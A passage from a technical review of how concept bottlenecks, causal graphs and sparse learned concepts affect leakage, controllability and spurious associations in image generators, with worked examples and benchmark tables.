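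The built-in bottleneck can leak information even when its probabilities look normal. The vectors *w*ᵢ⁺ and *w*ᵢ⁻ both depend on the whole internal state, so the "smiling" vectors can encode gender while *ĉ*ᵢ stays at 0.99. A user who sets "male" may get little change, because the vectors for smiling and hair still indicate a woman. This could partly explain the low steerability scores. The skip connections of a standard U-Net, which carry information around its middle, would also let the model bypass the bottleneck.

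In related work on classifiers, *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that users' corrections to the concepts raised accuracy less in a model with such vectors than in an ordinary concept bottleneck. The paper cautions that a model's response to corrections doesn't directly measure leakage.

### Removing the extra information

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual training inherently allows leakage. The concept loss requires each variable *z*ⱼ to contain enough information to predict its concept *c*ⱼ. Nothing requires it to leave out other information, so *z*ⱼ could encode the entire image and still achieve a perfect concept loss.

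Their remedy penalises what *z*ⱼ reveals about the picture *x* once the concept is known:

$$I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$$

A small extra network predicts *z*ⱼ from the concept's label alone, and training reduces the distance between the prediction and the actual value. For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are 3 and −3. All smiling faces therefore get values near 3, whatever their gender, which removes the code in the example.

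Almudévar and colleagues tested several kinds of classifier for information about factors outside the labelled concepts. The table shows the share of uncertainty about these factors that each classifier's variables removed, beyond what the concept labels explained. Lower values are better. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain simple 3D scenes, while CIFAR-10 and CUB contain photographs.

| Classifier | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB |
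|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 35.0% | 45.5% | 19.8% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 18.1% | 18.5% | 3.8% |
| Bottleneck with concept vectors | 43.2% | 15.8% | 27.2% | 3.9% |
| Strongest new penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% | 2.4% |

The design with concept vectors, which Ismail and colleagues adapted for generators, leaked more on MPI3D and CIFAR-10 than a model with no bottleneck. The new penalty removed all measured leakage from the simple scenes but very little from the CIFAR-10 photographs.

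It also reduced accuracy where the classifier had relied on the hidden information. On MPI3D, accuracy fell from 99.9% with an ordinary bottleneck to 24.9%, because the labelled concepts contain little information about the shape the classifier had to identify. On CUB, it fell from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues consider this loss appropriate, since the model no longer relies on unlabelled information for its answers. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses related penalties and reports that accuracy rose steadily as users corrected more groups of concepts.

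A generator has to generate everything the labels omit, so it needs an extra channel for that information, and that channel can leak too. Almudévar and colleagues propose a separate variable for unlabelled information as future work.

Preventing leakage also wouldn't remove the correlation from the generator. If 60% of the smiling faces in training are women, a generator given only a leak-free "smiling" variable will still draw women 60% of the time. A separate variable for gender lets the user override this, provided the generator can draw the requested combination of smile and gender.

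### Why orthogonal vectors can still depend on each other

The orthogonality loss compares the directions of two vectors within one picture. Independence is about how their values vary across many pictures. Let *s* be 1 for a smiling face and −1 for any other, and suppose the "smiling" vector and the extra vector are

$$w_{\text{smile}} = (s, 0), \qquad w_{\text{extra}} = (0, s)$$

If the extra vector is the "smiling" vector turned by 90 degrees, the two are at right angles in every picture, so the orthogonality loss is zero, yet each completely determines the other. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024), which uses the same loss, says it should prevent the unknown concepts from being mere transformations of the known ones, but this rotation is such a transformation.

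The loss can also penalize vectors that are independent. If *t* is a fair coin toss unrelated to the smile, the vectors (*s*, 0) and (*t*, 0) are independent but always lie on the same line, so the loss is at its maximum. *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) imposes right angles between the named concepts, and *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) imposes them between the directions for concepts in a trained network. These constraints therefore don't guarantee independence either. They may still separate concepts in practice, and the loss Ismail and colleagues used did improve steerability.

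Madsen and colleagues replace the cosine with a penalty on covariance across a batch of examples. This gives the right answer in the two examples above, because *s* has a covariance of 1 with itself and 0 with *t*. But covariance only detects linear dependence. If *x* follows a standard normal distribution, *x* and *x*² have zero covariance, even though *x* determines *x*².

Requiring an extra channel to be fully independent of the labelled concepts can make spurious associations worse if the real factors are correlated, as with the "usual setting" variable in the photo library. If 60% of smiling faces are women and 60% of unsmiling faces are men, a channel that had to be independent of smiling couldn't store gender, but it could store whether the gender is the usual one for that expression. Changing the smile while keeping that channel fixed would then change the gender too.

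### Larger bottlenecks and ways to check them

Steerling-8B, built by Madsen and colleagues, generates text, not images, but it shows that a labelled bottleneck can include over 33,000 named concepts. Just before the output, the model splits its internal state into a part for known concepts, a part for unknown ones and a remainder. These parts add up exactly to the internal state, so a user can calculate how much each concept contributed to a word. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times more computation in training.

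Its training also limits leakage by sometimes replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true labels. A decoder that receives only exact zeros and ones can't learn that 0.90 means a man. But these replacements become less frequent as training proceeds, so the decoder increasingly receives predicted values that could carry extra information.

A concept's name can be inaccurate even when its contribution is calculated exactly. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also contains information about gender. The calculated contribution correctly predicts the effect of changing the variable, but the name "sports" describes only part of what the variable does. Nobody can label everything by hand at this scale, so another trained model supplies the concept labels.

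Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to check what a variable responds to. Their system classifies skin lesions and chest X-rays using the internal state of a GAN. To locate a concept, it strengthens or weakens the concept by different amounts, redraws the image each time, and marks the regions that change consistently. Using different amounts is important because, as they point out, a large edit can also alter correlated features.

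The system predicted concepts about as well as the best earlier methods. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 63% for skin lesions and 39% for X-rays. Fang and colleagues judged how well it located the concepts only from example images, although the skin dataset includes expert markings of those locations. In a face generator, the same technique could show whether turning on "smiling" changes only the mouth and cheeks or also the hair. It would be less useful for detecting whether "smiling" also changes the person's gender, because that can alter the same parts of the face as a smile.

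## Does a causal graph between concepts help?

A concept bottleneck represents concepts but not how they affect one another, so when a user turns on "smiling", the system has no rule that the cheeks should rise and the gender should stay the same. Some generators therefore connect their concept variables in a structural causal model, with an arrow from each cause to its effects and an equation for each variable. The system can then calculate which other concepts an edit should change. In tests, this works best when someone changes a cause, such as age. When someone changes only an effect, for example by giving a woman a beard, the generator often seems to change the cause too.

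### Grey hair, age and gender

Suppose a collection of 1,000 portraits shows 300 older men, 100 older women, 200 younger men and 400 younger women. Age affects hair colour, so 60% of the older people and 5% of the younger ones have grey hair, whatever their gender. Gender affects neither age nor hair. The photographers simply picked more older men than older women, which links gender to age and, through age, to grey hair:

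$$\text{gender} \leftrightarrow \text{age} \rightarrow \text{grey hair}$$

Of the 270 people with grey hair, 240 are older and 190 are men. The table compares selecting portraits with setting a variable.

| | Older | Men | Grey hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All portraits | 40% | 50% | 27% |
| Select people with grey hair | 89% | 70% | 100% |
| Set hair to grey | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Select older people | 100% | 75% | 60% |
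| Set age to older | 100% | 50% | 60% |

Setting the hair replaces its equation with a constant. This leaves age unchanged, because age comes before hair in the graph, and also leaves gender unchanged. Setting age changes the hair but not gender. Given the prompt "grey hair", an ordinary generator trained on these portraits would act as if it were selecting from the portraits with grey hair, and so would produce mostly older people and mostly men.

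Editing one particular portrait requires a counterfactual, which also keeps everything else about that person. Let *u* be a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for all the other influences on someone's hair. The hair is grey if *u* is below 0.05 for a younger person, or below 0.6 for an older one. To show a younger, brown-haired woman as older, the system takes three steps:

1. Abduction infers the hidden influences from the portrait. Her hair is brown, so *u* is at least 0.05.
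2. Action sets her age to "older".
3. Prediction recalculates her hair with the same *u*. It is now grey with probability 0.55/0.95, or about 58%.

A younger woman whose hair is already grey has a *u* below 0.05, so she stays grey. The system also has to infer the hidden influences on the picture, such as the lighting and the shape of the face, to keep the person recognisable.

### Graphs inside generators

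CausalGAN, described earlier, samples new faces under an intervention. CausalVAE, from 2021, moved the causal graph into the hidden variables of an autoencoder and tied each variable to a labelled property. CausalDiffAE, from 2024, used such variables to steer a diffusion model. Aneesh Komanduri, one of CausalDiffAE's developers, says in AIhub's *Interview with Aneesh Komanduri* (2025) that conditioning a diffusion model this way can produce scenarios absent from the training data.

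Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Causal Generative Models with Property Control*, describe a later autoencoder, C2VAE, which handles causes and mere correlations separately. Its encoder turns a picture and its labels into independent noise values ε. A graph layer then computes the concept variables *w*:

$$w = A^{\top} w + \epsilon = (I - A^{\top})^{-1}\epsilon$$

The entry *A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from concept *i* to concept *j*, and training learns these strengths. With an arrow of strength 2 from age to hair, the equations are

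$$w_{\text{age}} = \epsilon_{\text{age}}, \qquad w_{\text{hair}} = 2\,w_{\text{age}} + \epsilon_{\text{hair}}$$

Raising the age variable by 1 raises the hair variable by 2, while setting the hair variable replaces the second equation and does not change age. The decoder generates the image from *w* and a separate vector for everything the labels omit.

A second layer represents correlations with a grid of zeros and ones that records which variables predict which labelled properties. Two properties count as correlated if they share a variable, as the light's position and the time of day do in drawings of a pendulum, a light and a shadow. Sharing a variable suits properties that can't vary separately, but it would be wrong for age and gender in the portraits, because making a woman older would also make her more like a man.

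C2VAE also generates requested attributes by searching only over variables that have no causes. For a request for grey hair, it would make the person older, which is closer to selecting people who have grey hair than to setting hair color directly.

On the pendulum drawings, the average error in the controlled properties was 0.18 for C2VAE, 0.48 for CausalVAE and 0.23 for SemiVAE, an autoencoder without a graph. When Zhao and colleagues gave C2VAE the true graph and correlations instead of learned ones, the drawings became more realistic but the error rose to 0.65. Control also got worse on the other two datasets, although the paper's text says that both versions achieved the best control throughout. If C2VAE's advantage came from having the correct graph, supplying it should have improved control, so the advantage probably comes from another part of the design.

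*Counterfactual Generative Networks* (2021) uses a simpler causal structure, with no arrows between concepts. Three networks produce an object's shape, its texture and the background, and a composer combines them. Each network receives random noise and a class label. During training, an ordinary conditional GAN provides the main pictures to imitate. After training, the system makes counterfactual images by randomly picking a separate label for each network. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow a billion combinations, such as the shape of a fish with the background of a cup.

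Such pictures are useful for training classifiers. In the photo library, the background alone predicts the object correctly 90% of the time. With independent labels, the background would predict it no better than chance, so a classifier would have to use the object itself, which should make it more robust when backgrounds change. But independence also removes real effects of the background on the object. A fish on a desk should lie on its side, but the shape network gets no information about the background.

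### Scoring a picture of something that never happened

Nobody has a photograph of the same woman, at the same moment, 30 years older. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, therefore derived indirect measures from the logical properties of counterfactuals. Let *F*(*x*, *a*, *a*′) be the edited version of picture *x* when its attributes change from *a* to *a*′. In the form used by *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), the measures are

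$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Composition} &= L_1\big(x,\; F(x,a,a)\big)\\
\text{Reversibility} &= L_1\big(x,\; F(F(x,a,a'),a',a)\big)\\
\text{Effectiveness} &= L_k\big(a'_k,\; P_k(F(x,a,a'))\big)
\end{aligned}$$

Here *L*₁ is the difference between two pictures, *P*ₖ is a network that predicts attribute *k* from a picture, and *L*ₖ is the error in that prediction. Composition tests whether the original picture comes back when nothing is changed, and reversibility tests whether it comes back after an edit is undone. Effectiveness tests whether an edit gives the attributes their required values.

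Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues (2024) add two criteria, realism and minimality, in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation*. An edit is minimal if it changes no more than it has to. They measure this by comparing distances inside an autoencoder. The edited picture should move away from the original's class, but no further than real pictures with the new attribute.

A system can do well on some of these measures without being useful. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original picture gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out composition because it is ill-defined under guidance, presumably because guidance alters a picture even when no attribute changes.

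Effectiveness has two weaknesses that matter more here. The system's own graph sets the required values of any downstream attributes, so if the graph wrongly showed ageing as a cause of gender, turning a woman into a man while ageing her would count as a success. The reading network can also be wrong. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) calls it a "pseudo-oracle". It learned from ordinary photographs, so it may read any bearded face as male.

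### What the benchmark found

Melistas and colleagues compared a variational autoencoder (VAE), a hierarchical version with several layers of hidden variables (HVAE) and a GAN. They gave all three the same causal graphs for handwritten digits, celebrity faces and brain scans. The HVAE did best on most measures. On faces with four linked attributes, for example, its reconstructions differed from the originals less than half as much as the other models' did, on a scale meant to match human perception. However, the face attributes had no effect on its images until the researchers added training against classifiers, and it failed on larger images (256 by 256 pixels).

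The digits are a good test of changing an effect because setting a stroke's brightness should not change its thickness. The table shows the average error in thickness after each kind of edit.

| Model | Thickness set | Digit set | Brightness set |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVAE | 0.086 | 0.117 | 0.224 |
| VAE | 0.109 | 0.139 | 0.333 |
| GAN | 0.228 | 0.393 | 0.680 |

In all three models, changing the brightness disturbed the thickness far more than changing the digit did. Under the graph, the thickness should have stayed fixed, but the part of each model that generates the picture had learned from strokes in which thickness and brightness were correlated. Some of the error may come from the network that measures thickness, which could mismeasure unusually bright or faint strokes. Melistas and colleagues judged from example pictures that the thickness stayed the same.

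A graph can also calculate an effect that the generator fails to draw. After edits to age, the F1 score for baldness was about 2% in every model. The researchers attribute the low scores to the small number of bald people in the training data.

### Adding a graph to Stable Diffusion

*Causal-Adapter* (2025) attaches a causal model to Stable Diffusion 1.5 without changing the generator's own weights. A person supplies the graph and labelled training pictures. For each attribute *y*ᵢ with causes Paᵢ, the system learns an equation

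$$y_i = f_i(\text{Pa}_i) + u_i$$

where *u*ᵢ is noise. It then turns each value into an artificial word for the prompt:

$$v_i = c_i + g_i(y_i)$$

The vector *c*ᵢ identifies the attribute, and *g*ᵢ shifts it according to the value, so the prompt can express a precise number such as the volume of a brain region. A trainable copy of half the generator takes this prompt as input and adjusts the frozen network. An extra loss makes the vectors for different attributes less alike. To edit a photograph, the system runs the diffusion process backwards to recover its noise, sets an attribute, recalculates the effects and generates a new picture from the same noise.

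The researchers tested the model on the benchmark's faces and brain scans. Its face reconstructions were about seven times closer to the originals than the HVAE's, and its pictures looked more realistic. The next table shows F1 scores after an edit to the beard. Gender influences beards in the graph, so changing the beard should leave gender the same.

| Model | Beard has the requested value | Gender is unchanged |
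|---|---|---|
| VAE | 29.6% | 95.9% |
| GAN | 23.3% | 92.0% |
| HVAE | 44.1% | 99.4% |
| Causal-Adapter | 52.1% | 74.5% |

Causal-Adapter changes the beard most often, but it also alters the gender most. The comparison somewhat favors the older models, because gender is easy to preserve when the beard isn't added, and the HVAE had extra training against classifiers. Even so, a graph ought to help most with this kind of edit, and it didn't prevent the unintended change in gender.

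A better connection between attributes and pictures did reduce the side effect. A test on 400 faces compared three versions, all of which used the causal model. The plain version, which added the attributes directly to the image data, scored 59.7% for gender after beard edits. Using artificial words instead raised the score to 72.1%, and the extra loss raised it to 74.5%. Stronger guidance reduced the plain version's score from 65.1% to 57.8% but raised the full version's from 67.8% to 79.0%, so guidance seems to amplify the side effect only when the attributes are poorly separated.

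The paper also compares Causal-Adapter with editors that take text instructions. For beard edits on a subset of the faces, Causal-Adapter got the beard right 80% of the time and the gender 48%, against 86% and 50% for Nano Banana 2. Causal-Adapter did better on edits to age (72% against 44%) and gender (100% against 68%). All four systems tested had gender scores between 36% and 50% after beard edits. The classifier may be labelling every bearded face male, in which case these gender scores are poor evidence of what the pictures show.

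### When the right graph helps

The pendulum drawings allow a cleaner test, because the laws that determine the shadows are known. *Causal-Adapter* reports the average error in each variable after moving the light, with no graph, with a graph that has an incorrect arrow, and with the correct graph.

| Variable | No graph | Wrong graph | Right graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum angle | 0.183 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
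| Light position | 0.173 | 0.062 | 0.041 |
| Shadow length | 0.235 | 0.104 | 0.051 |
| Shadow position | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The graph clearly helps here. Without it, moving the light leaves the shadow values unchanged, so the generator receives a physically impossible combination and reconciles the values by moving the pendulum too. Supplying the correct shadow values directly worked about as well as using the right graph, so the benefit comes from giving the generator consistent values. Any reliable way of calculating them would work.

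The advantage disappears when someone sets an effect rather than a cause. Setting the shadow's length directly left an error of 0.489 in that length, almost ten times the error after moving the light and about the same as CausalDiffAE's 0.492. Setting the shadow's position also raised the error in the pendulum's angle to 0.259. These failures matter less here because shadows in real scenes always match the light. But some young people do have grey hair, and a user may well ask for a combination that never occurs in reality.

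### Asking a language model for the graph

Komanduri and Wu (2026), in *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling*, avoid both labels and training. Their system, FM-CGM, gives a picture and a description to the text-and-image model Qwen3-VL, which names the main concepts, draws arrows between them, proposes edits and works out what else should change. For instance, if an edit changes rain to sunshine, wet hair becomes dry. FM-CGM has no equations, so Qwen3-VL also chooses the new values.

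The image generator SDXL then makes the edit. Its noise prediction for the changed concept gets an extra term for each effect *c*:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t, Y_i) + \sum_{c} s_c\, M_c \left[\epsilon(x_t, Y_c) - \epsilon(x_t)\right]$$

*Y*ᵢ describes the changed concept, *Y*_c describes the effect, *s*_c sets the strength, and the mask *M*_c limits the change to the relevant part of the picture.

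The researchers compared their method with two standard editing methods on 75 celebrity portraits and 75 everyday scenes. They used a vision-language model to check whether each edited picture had the required values, and a perceptual distance (LPIPS) to measure how much it differed from the original.

| Method | Required values, faces | Required values, scenes | Average distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|
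| DDIM inversion | 79.2% | 74.1% | 0.480 |
| DDPM inversion | 75.6% | 65.5% | 0.214 |
| FM-CGM | 85.4% | 76.2% | 0.187 |

The two standard methods received a full prompt that included the effects Qwen3-VL had worked out. The table therefore compares ways of editing a picture, and the gains may come entirely from the masks and separate guidance terms. Komanduri and Wu didn't test the graph by running their own editor with and without the effects, and they didn't check the arrows against a known graph. A language model learns from text in which grey hair and distinguished men often appear together, so it could propose a causal arrow where there is only a correlation.

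### Wrong arrows and missing concepts

With the portraits, suppose a developer draws the arrow from grey hair to age. This graph fits the data perfectly, because

$$p(\text{age})\,p(\text{hair} \mid \text{age}) = p(\text{hair})\,p(\text{age} \mid \text{hair})$$

But the system would now produce the spurious association because the graph specifies it. Setting the hair to grey would make 89% of people older, and setting everyone's age to "older" would leave only 27% with grey hair.

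Leaving out a concept can have a similar effect. Grey hair appears in 38% of the men and 16% of the women, so an arrow from gender to hair looks reasonable to a developer who has no labels for age. With that arrow, changing a woman into a man would raise the chance of grey hair from 16% to 38%. If the model included age, gender would have no influence in the hair equation. The methods in the benchmark assume a known graph and no hidden common causes, but people can easily create hidden links when they choose photographs for a collection.

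The usual scores may not show when an arrow in the graph is wrong. For the brain scans, *Causal-Adapter* reports an error of about 0.03 in the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, whichever graph the system used. Yet in the example pictures, changing the brain's volume also changes the ventricles when the system uses the right graph, and rarely does when it has no graph. The errors may be similar because the target values came from the graph under test, which would mean each version was scored against its own prediction.

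Researchers can also let the system learn the graph's arrows. This worked well on the pendulum drawings, but *Causal-Adapter* calls it fundamentally challenging to recover the full graph from ordinary face images or brain scans, because those datasets contain no interventions. Learning links from image-text pairs is difficult for the same reason.

The graphs in these experiments are small, with four attributes for the benchmark's faces and six for the brain scans. Four concepts form six pairs, each of which may need an arrow, while the 33,000 concepts in Steerling-8B's bottleneck would form more than 540 million pairs. The Causal-Adapter researchers dropped the graph for a test on 100 full-body photographs with three labelled attributes because a comprehensive graph would be hard to construct for such varied scenes. Even a complete graph wouldn't prevent leakage, since a variable can carry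 information beyond what its name and arrows represent.

### Why the right graph may not settle the answer

Even if every arrow is correct, the answer for one person can depend on the form of the equations. In the portrait example, a single number *u* determined a person's hair at both ages, so a woman who went grey young would certainly be grey when older. If two independent random numbers determined her hair instead, one for each age, the same woman would have only a 60% chance of being grey when older.

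Both versions give the same percentages for the whole collection, including the percentages that result from setting age or hair, so even an experiment that assigned people's ages at random could not distinguish them. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals cannot, in general, be identified from data because deep generators are so flexible.

Developers can rule out the second version by adding the sensible assumption that ageing never turns grey hair brown again, but most visual details have no such rule. *Causal-Adapter* offers reversibility as evidence that its edits preserve the right hidden influences, and on faces it recovered the originals much better than an earlier diffusion method. The paper acknowledges that reversibility isn't a guarantee. A perfectly reversible edit could still give a woman the wrong wrinkles.

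## Do sparse learned concepts improve text-to-image models?

Labelled bottlenecks and most causal graphs require someone to name the concepts first. Other systems learn their concept variables from pictures and text with a preference for sparsity, meaning few links between concepts or few concepts active at once. Some have proofs that the learned variables match the real factors under certain assumptions. The sparse systems tend to follow prompts better, or edit pictures more cleanly, than the models their developers compared them with. But in the one case where the gain can be broken down, most of it comes from a new text encoder and further training. The tests also mostly measure something other than spurious associations.

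### How ConceptAligner works

*Learning Vision and Language Concepts for Controllable Image Generation* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) presents a text-to-image model with separate variables for the content of the text and the content of the image. *Create and edit images like a smart artist* (2025), an article from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, explains the motivation. If a user adds a crown to a prompt for a dog, an ordinary generator often draws a different dog in a different pose, because a small change in wording can alter the whole embedding.

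The system, called ConceptAligner, has four parts:

1. A text network converts the prompt's embeddings into 64 text concepts. It has a fixed number of slots, each of which collects information from the whole prompt, so a prompt of any length produces 64 vectors.
2. An image encoder extracts a noise variable, which stands for everything in the picture that the text doesn't explain.
3. A concept network computes visual concepts from the text concepts. A mask allows only a few links between the two.
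4. A diffusion transformer draws the picture from the visual concepts instead of the original embeddings. The researchers adapted this generator with LoRA, a technique that trains small additions to a network's weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

One way to write the role of the mask is

$$v_j = g_j\left(m_j \odot t,\; \epsilon_j\right)$$

Here *t* is the list of text concepts, *v*ⱼ is one visual concept, ε is the noise variable, and *m*ⱼ is a list of zeros and ones that multiplies *t* entry by entry. If *m*ⱼ has a zero for the crown's text concept, changing the crown can't affect *v*ⱼ. When a user replaces "diamond crown" with "flower crown" and keeps the noise fixed, only the visual concepts linked to the crown should change.

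### Conditions for recovering the concepts

Xie and colleagues prove component-wise identifiability, which means each learned variable should match one real factor. MBZUAI describes two conditions for this: the data must be diverse enough for visual concepts to vary in different ways, and each text concept must influence only a limited set of visual concepts. Two later papers from the same group, *Learning by Analogy* and *Beyond the Black Box*, state closely related conditions mathematically.

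For diversity, Kong and colleagues in *Learning by Analogy* consider *n* concepts *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ that depend on something at a higher level, *h*, such as the kind of animal. They define a vector of 2*n* derivatives:

$$w(z,h) = \left(\frac{\partial \log p(z\mid h)}{\partial z_1},\dots,\frac{\partial \log p(z\mid h)}{\partial z_n},\;\frac{\partial^2 \log p(z\mid h)}{\partial z_1^2},\dots,\frac{\partial^2 \log p(z\mid h)}{\partial z_n^2}\right)$$

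The condition requires 2*n* + 1 values of *h* for which the 2*n* differences *w*(*z*, *h*ₖ) − *w*(*z*, *h*₀) are linearly independent. If each concept follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its two entries in *w* are (μ − *z*)/σ² and −1/σ². Two concepts, such as eye size and nose length, would need at least five kinds of animal across which the concepts' means and variances vary independently, and 1,000 concepts would need 2,001 values of *h*. If only the means differed, half the entries in every difference would be zero and the condition would fail.

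For sparsity, Kong and colleagues in *Beyond the Black Box* require each part *r* to have a group *S* of wholes that share that part and no other:

$$\bigcap_{Z \in S} \text{parts}(Z) = \{r\}$$

Suppose bicycles have wheels, a frame and handlebars, cars have wheels, doors and a roof, and jet skis have handlebars and a hull. Bicycles and cars share only wheels, and bicycles and jet skis share only handlebars, so the condition holds for wheels and handlebars. It fails for the frame, which appears only in bicycles and always with wheels and handlebars. The paper's own example is a knight and a horse that always appear together. A model will merge them, like the cows and mountains described earlier.

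### Preserving a picture is different from breaking an association

The main test of ConceptAligner uses Emu-Edit, a benchmark with 3,589 pairs of prompts such as "a smiling dog" and "a surprised dog". MBZUAI reports that ConceptAligner beat Stable Diffusion 3.5 and six other systems on every measure of controllability. In one example, the user swaps a Labrador's diamond crown for a flower crown. The other models also alter the shop sign behind the dog, while ConceptAligner changes only the crown.

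The repainted sign is an unwanted change, but probably not a spurious association, which would push pictures in a consistent direction. Flower crowns don't usually appear with a particular kind of shop sign, so the new sign is more likely random variation.

Suppose two models each edit 100 pictures of unsmiling people, half men and half women, to make them smile. Model A redraws each person from scratch. Model B usually keeps the person but associates smiling with women.

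| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men who become women | 25 | 10 |
| Women who become men | 25 | 0 |
| People whose gender stays the same | 50 | 90 |
| Women after the edit | 50 | 60 |

Model B preserves gender far better, but it is the only one with a spurious association. A test could separate the two problems by recording the direction of each unrequested change as well as its size.

An edit test can also miss a spurious association. If a model always draws fish in water, changing "an orange fish" to "a blue fish" leaves the water unchanged, and the model gets a perfect preservation score. Emu-Edit is therefore good evidence of control, but weak evidence that ConceptAligner has fewer spurious associations.

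### A sparse mask can keep the wrong link

Limiting the number of links favours the ones that predict pictures best, and a spurious link can predict very well. In the photo library described earlier, half of all pictures show water, but 90% of the fish pictures do. If the captions don't mention the setting, a link from "fish" to the visual concept for water reduces the average loss in predicting water from 0.69 to 0.33, so a model limited to a few links would tend to keep it.

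If every caption mentioned the setting, "fish" wouldn't help predict water, and the mask could drop the link without making predictions worse. So a sparse mask may remove a spurious association when captions include the associated concept, but training doesn't favor removing it when captions leave that concept out, as web captions usually do when the setting is typical.

The noise variable doesn't clearly solve this. If it must be independent of the text, as noise variables usually are, it can encode "usual setting" but not "water". Changing the object would then also change the scene, as in the earlier example.

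Xie and colleagues offer a partial remedy with SmartCLIP, which learns a mask for each caption. They argue that both short and long captions cause problems. Several short captions may describe different regions of the same picture, which makes it unclear what information the encoder should keep. A long caption lists a chair, a pen, a flower and the floor together, so training never requires the encoder to represent them separately. They recommend giving each picture several captions that overlap but differ. Captions that mention the water would favor a sparse mask that leaves water out of the concept of fish, but rewriting captions cannot add a picture of a fish on a desk to the training data.

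ConceptAligner has a similar limit. Its developers, quoted by MBZUAI, say they can't isolate a concept that never appears in the training data. They also find celebrities difficult, because a celebrity's identity combines hair, eyes and style.

### How a peacock could eat rice

*Learning by Analogy* addresses the harder problem of drawing combinations that are absent from the training data. Kong and colleagues assume that a text description *d* determines which high-level concepts are present, and that these produce lower-level concepts, and finally the picture *x*. Each variable *v* below the top level has its own equation, or module:

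$$v = g_v\left(\text{Pa}(v),\, \epsilon_v\right)$$

Pa(*v*) are the causes of *v*, and ε is noise. In this model, "peacock" and "chicken" both produce a beak and wings, but "peacock" also produces a colourful tail and "chicken" a comb.

Their composition theorem says that a model which matches the true process on the training combinations will also match it on a new combination *d* if, for every hidden variable *z*, some training combination *d̃* satisfies

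$$\text{supp}\left(\text{Pa}(z) \mid d\right) \subseteq \text{supp}\left(\text{Pa}(z) \mid \tilde d\right)$$

The support, written supp, is the set of values that can occur, so this is the condition described earlier: training must already cover each module's inputs, though different pictures can cover different modules. A simplified version of "peacock eating rice" needs the following:

| Variable | Its causes | Training pictures that cover them |
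|---|---|---|
| Beak | kind of bird | peacocks |
| Tail | kind of bird | peacocks |
| Grains | rice | rice |
| Pecking | beak, grains | chickens eating rice |

The pecking row is the hardest to satisfy because the peacock's beak has to fall within the range of chicken beaks that the model has seen with rice. That is plausible for a peacock but not for a toucan, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a toucan eating rice unless the training pictures show another large-beaked bird eating rice.

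Sparsity helps because the training set has to cover fewer combinations of inputs when a module has few causes. If each cause is yes-or-no, a module with two causes has four possible inputs, and one with ten has 1,024. If pecking also depended on the tail, the training set would need a picture of a bird with a colourful tail eating rice, which is close to the missing picture.

According to the paper's discussion, a model can draw the peacock "if and only if" it has already learned the interaction between beak and rice, but the theorem proves only the "if". A model that lacks the module for that interaction might still get the picture right.

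The theorem also assumes a model with the right hidden structure. A further theorem shows that image-text pairs can reveal this structure, given the diversity condition and three others. The image must preserve all the information in the hidden concepts, the concepts must have smooth distributions, and concepts at the same level must be independent once the level above is known. The proof uses the text to identify the top level, then uses each level to identify the one below. The smoothness condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, which gives absent concepts a constant value, because a constant does not have a smooth distribution.

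### From the theorem to attention maps

Kong and colleagues apply these ideas in HierDiff, a modified version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Nobody can observe the hidden levels or links directly, so HierDiff uses substitutes for both.

Denoising steps stand in for levels. When a picture is very noisy, only its coarse content is recoverable, so the researchers treat noisy steps as high-level and later steps as low-level. A language model, Qwen 2.5, breaks the prompt into three local descriptions. At step *t*, the generator mixes the cross-attention output for the full prompt, *A*_full, with the outputs for the local descriptions:

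$$A_t = \left(1-s(t)\right)A_{\text{full}} + \frac{s(t)}{3}\sum_{m=1}^{3} A_{\text{local}}^{(m)}, \qquad s(t) = \cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{2(T-1)}\right)$$

Sampling starts at *t* = *T* − 1, where *s* is 0 and the full prompt has all the weight, and ends at *t* = 0, where the local descriptions have all of it. Halfway through, the local descriptions already have 71% of the weight.

The method uses attention maps as a proxy for links. To discourage unnecessary interactions, training penalises overlap between the regions that different local descriptions attend to. But overlap in a picture is only a rough guide to causation. A lamp can affect a wall across the room without overlapping it. The peacock's beak does overlap the rice it picks up, and if separate local descriptions cover the beak and the rice, the penalty discourages an interaction the image needs.

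On DPG-Bench, a set of 1,065 detailed prompts, HierDiff scored 79.28, compared with 63.18 for plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 74.91 for ELLA, which also connects that generator to a language model. However, besides its treatment of levels and links, HierDiff has a stronger text encoder than the plain model (FLAN-T5-XL) and was trained further on LayoutSAM, a dataset with detailed local captions. The paper's ablation lets us separate the effects of these changes. The next table covers four of the benchmark's five categories.

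| Model | Global | Entity | Relation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 74.63 | 74.23 | 73.49 | 67.81 |
| ELLA | 84.03 | 84.61 | 84.03 | 80.79 |
| HierDiff with only the full prompt | 85.15 | 84.95 | 86.29 | 85.64 |
| HierDiff with local descriptions but no penalty | 83.09 | 86.44 | 87.14 | 85.56 |
| Full HierDiff | 85.77 | 85.15 | 86.82 | 87.77 |

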